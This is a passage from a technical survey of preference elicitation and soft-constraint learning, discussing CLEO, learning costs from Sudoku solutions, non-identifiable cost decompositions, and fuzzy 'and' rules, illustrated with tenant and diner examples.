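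Asking for even 10% of the degrees can mean many questions. A problem with ten attributes, five values each and 22 constraints on pairs of attributes has 22 · 25 + 10 · 5 = 600 degrees, so 10% is 60 questions. Real preferences may need fewer, because they usually follow patterns that random degrees lack. For example, a tenant who gives a 45-minute commute a degree of 3 is unlikely to give a 60-minute commute a lower one. The solvers in these experiments could not use such patterns.

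If the tenant stops answering early, the solver may have to recommend an option that might not be optimal. It can use the minimax regret criterion, which selects the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best option, is smallest. Suppose the tenant says only that the degree for a 45-minute commute is between 1 and 4. Choosing A loses at most 1, because C's total is at least 4. Choosing C loses at most 2, because its total could be 7. The solver therefore recommends A.

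### Comparing complete options

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, object that both methods assume accurate and consistent answers. They also argue that people find it easier to compare two complete schedules than to assign a number to the order of two activities within a schedule. They did not test their own method, CLEO, against that of Gelain and colleagues because their simulated users make mistakes, which the earlier method can't handle.

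CLEO shows the user two complete options and asks which is better. It then looks for a few weighted soft constraints that explain the answers so far. Each constraint is a single condition or a combination of up to three, such as living close to both the kindergarten and one's parents. CLEO finds the best option under the current weights and, if the user isn't satisfied, asks for a comparison with a different option.

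In one experiment, simulated users with hidden preferences looked for a place to build a house, and their judgements included random errors. On average, CLEO needed 22 comparisons to find the best location when the user had three soft constraints, and 69 when the user had nine. Some runs went much worse. With three constraints, the loss in value after 40 comparisons still varied by about 45 percentage points across the middle half of the runs. Campigotto and colleagues found that some runs had stopped improving because the questions were not informative enough to correct a bad start.

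They also compared CLEO with a method by Guo and Sanner on problems with yes-or-no attributes. With ten attributes, CLEO found the favourite option after 25 comparisons on average, while the other method still lost more than 10% of the possible value after 50. But Guo and Sanner's method assumes that each attribute contributes separately, and the hidden preferences always included combinations of three attributes. We therefore learn more from this experiment about how much wrongly assuming independence hurts the results than about the best way to ask questions.

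### Learning costs from examples

A program can also work backwards from examples. Suppose a diner gives the four earlier meals total costs of 4 for fish with white wine, 6 for fish with red, 3 for meat with red and 7 for meat with white. The program has to divide these totals between a constraint on the main course and a constraint on its pairing with the wine. Under the sum rule, each rating gives one equation:

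fish + (fish, white) = 4
fish + (fish, red) = 6
meat + (meat, red) = 3
meat + (meat, white) = 7

There are six unknown costs and only four equations, so fish by itself can cost anything from 0 to 4, and meat anything from 0 to 3, as long as the pairing costs make up the difference. Under the maximum rule, the equations restrict the costs differently. If both fish meals had a value of 4, for example, either fish itself or both of its pairings would cost 4.

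Rossi and colleagues trace work on learning soft constraints to a 1998 paper by Rossi and Sperduti. It used gradient descent, which starts with guesses and repeatedly changes each cost in the direction that reduces the error. If the costs of fish and of its pairing with white wine both start at 1, they total 2 when they should total 4, so gradient descent raises both equally until each reaches 2. Under the maximum rule, it would change only the larger of two unequal costs, because a small change to the other doesn't affect the maximum. In 2004, Rossi and Sperduti built learning into an interactive system where users could also rate the solutions it proposed.

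In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce the cost functions. The network takes a description of a problem, such as a picture of a Sudoku grid, and returns costs for pairs of attributes. A solver then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. The training examples are solved problems rather than ratings, and some values in the solutions may be missing.

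A program can learn costs from solutions alone by converting each assignment's total cost into a probability. An assignment with total cost *V* has a probability proportional to e⁻ⱽ, so a meal with a cost of 3 is about 2.7 times as probable as one with a cost of 4. Training adjusts the costs to make the observed solutions probable. Calculating the exact probability of a Sudoku solution would require adding up 9⁸¹ terms, one for each way to fill the grid. A standard approximation instead calculates the probability of each cell's value given all the other cells, which takes only 81 · 9 = 729 terms.

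A network trained with this approximation has trouble learning hard constraints. In a completed grid, the other numbers in a row determine the number in any given cell. Once the network has learned the rule for rows, it can predict every cell, so further training does little to teach it the rules for columns and boxes. A solver needs all three rules to fill a mostly empty grid. Defresne and colleagues changed the training objective so that the network can learn such constraints too.

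With this change, their system solved hard Sudoku puzzles with 100% accuracy, even when trained on few examples. It did equally well on Sudoku puzzles with many solutions and on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. They report that on Sudoku it needed only a fraction of the data and training time of other methods that combine neural networks with reasoning. It also worked on protein design problems with more than 1,000 attributes and 20 values per attribute.

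These results are strong evidence that a program can recover costs and constraints from solutions, but weaker evidence that it can learn preferences. Every correct Sudoku solution obeys the same rules, while two tenants may want different things and one tenant may choose inconsistently. The probability model can allow for inconsistent choices, but it represents how consistent they are by the size of the costs. Doubling all the costs keeps the ranking of the meals the same but makes the lowest-cost meal more probable, so someone who chooses more consistently will seem to have larger costs.

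### Different costs, same ranking

For the diner's ratings, one solution is a cost of 4 for fish and 0 for meat, as in the original tables. Another is 0 for fish and 3 for meat. Each column below adds up to the same totals:

| Cost | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fish alone | 4 | 0 |
| Meat alone | 0 | 3 |
| Fish with white wine | 0 | 4 |
| Fish with red wine | 2 | 6 |
| Meat with red wine | 3 | 0 |
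| Meat with white wine | 7 | 4 |

No matter how many ratings of complete meals the program collects, it cannot use them to tell these solutions apart. Solvers use the same freedom when they move costs between constraints to get a better lower bound.

The difference doesn't matter for choosing among the four meals, but it does if the diner decides not to drink wine and the program drops the pairing constraint. The program then recommends meat under the first solution and fish under the second. Reading the individual costs as explanations would also be a mistake, since the first solution suggests that the diner dislikes fish and the second that the diner dislikes meat.

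Adding constraints is safer than removing them. Defresne and colleagues note that a user can restrict a learned problem further without retraining the network. If the restaurant runs out of red wine, for instance, both solutions rank fish with white wine first. A rating for each main course without wine would show which solution is right.

Choices provide even less information than ratings. A tenant who picks C over A may give rent a high weight or may dislike any single large violation, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

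### What does a degree of 0.5 mean?

To test how people combine degrees, researchers must first measure the degrees. Critics of fuzzy sets have long complained that partial membership is too subjective to measure. *Fuzzy Concept Combination* (Douven, 2021) describes an answer based on similarity. Researchers ask people how similar various objects are and place the objects in a space where similar ones are close together. They also ask which objects are typical examples of each concept.

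The next step is to select one typical example of each concept and assign every object to the concept whose example is nearest. An object's degree of membership in a concept is the fraction of all possible selections that place it under that concept. With four concepts and two typical examples of each, there are 2⁴ = 16 selections, so an object that falls under the first concept in eight of them belongs to it to degree 0.5.

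In one study, more than 1,000 people rated the similarity of 49 container shapes. Researchers used the ratings to predict the degree to which each shape was a bowl or a vase, and the predictions closely matched the judgements of over 500 participants. A study of colours between blue and green gave similar results. So people's graded judgements of such concepts are more regular than the critics feared. It is less clear how to apply the method to a concept like "satisfactory rent", because tenants with different incomes would disagree about the typical examples.

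### Minimum, product or something in between?

Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno took up the choice between the two classic rules for a graded "and" in *On the suitability of minimum and product operators* (1979). Zysno and Zimmermann (1980), in *Latent connectives in human decision making*, then proposed a compensatory rule, in which a high degree on one criterion can partly make up for a low degree on another. For two degrees of satisfaction *a* and *b*, it gives

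(*a* · *b*)^(1−*γ*) · (1 − (1 − *a*) · (1 − *b*))^*γ*,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers can fit to people's judgements. At *γ* = 0 the rule is the product. At *γ* = 1 it is a form of "or", under which one fully satisfied criterion is enough.

The tenant's membership degrees for rent and commute are 0.5 and 1 for flat A, and 0.7 and 0.7 for flat C. Here is how the rules rate them, with the ordinary average for comparison:

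| Rule | A | C | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.7 | C |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.49 | A |
| Compensatory, *γ* = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | A |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.7 | A |

If a tenant prefers A, that is evidence against the minimum but doesn't distinguish between the other rules. An overall rating gives more information. The minimum and the product never rate an option above its lowest degree, so a rating of 0.7 for A would be evidence against both. It would also conflict with every c-semiring on this scale, because combining degrees in a c-semiring never raises a value.

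A semiring could still model the tenant's choices despite such a rating. The average gives A a rating of 0.75, which no c-semiring would, but for a fixed number of criteria it ranks options in the same order as the sum of their violations. A formula can therefore fail to match people's ratings in an experiment and still rank the options as they do.

The compensatory rule does lead to a different ranking once there are three criteria. Suppose A's rent rises to 1,260 euros, which lowers its degree to 0.48. With *γ* = 0.5 and the formula extended to include noise, the ratings are:

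| Noise on both streets | A | C | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB, degree 1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | C |
| 68 dB, degree 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | A |

As with the ordered weighted average, the noise level that the flats share affects which one is better, so no sum of separate functions can reproduce the reversal. The differences are small, so an experiment would need many judgements to detect them. The reversal also requires a third criterion that the options share, so an experiment with only two criteria couldn't detect it.

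Averaging over participants can also mislead. If half of them use the minimum and rate A 0.5, and the other half use the average and rate it 0.75, the mean rating is 0.625. The compensatory rule matches that mean with *γ* of about 0.32, although no participant uses it. Researchers would have to fit the rule to each person separately to notice this. They would also have to test more than one kind of decision, since someone may let a short commute make up for a high rent but refuse to let a low price make up for an unsafe building.

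Douven designed an experiment to test the better-known rules for a graded "and" with degrees measured by similarity. It takes the degrees for single concepts from the earlier studies, uses each rule to predict the degree for a combined concept, and compares the predictions with participants' judgements. The test is cleaner because the degrees for the single concepts come from the similarity model rather than from the ratings the rule has to explain.
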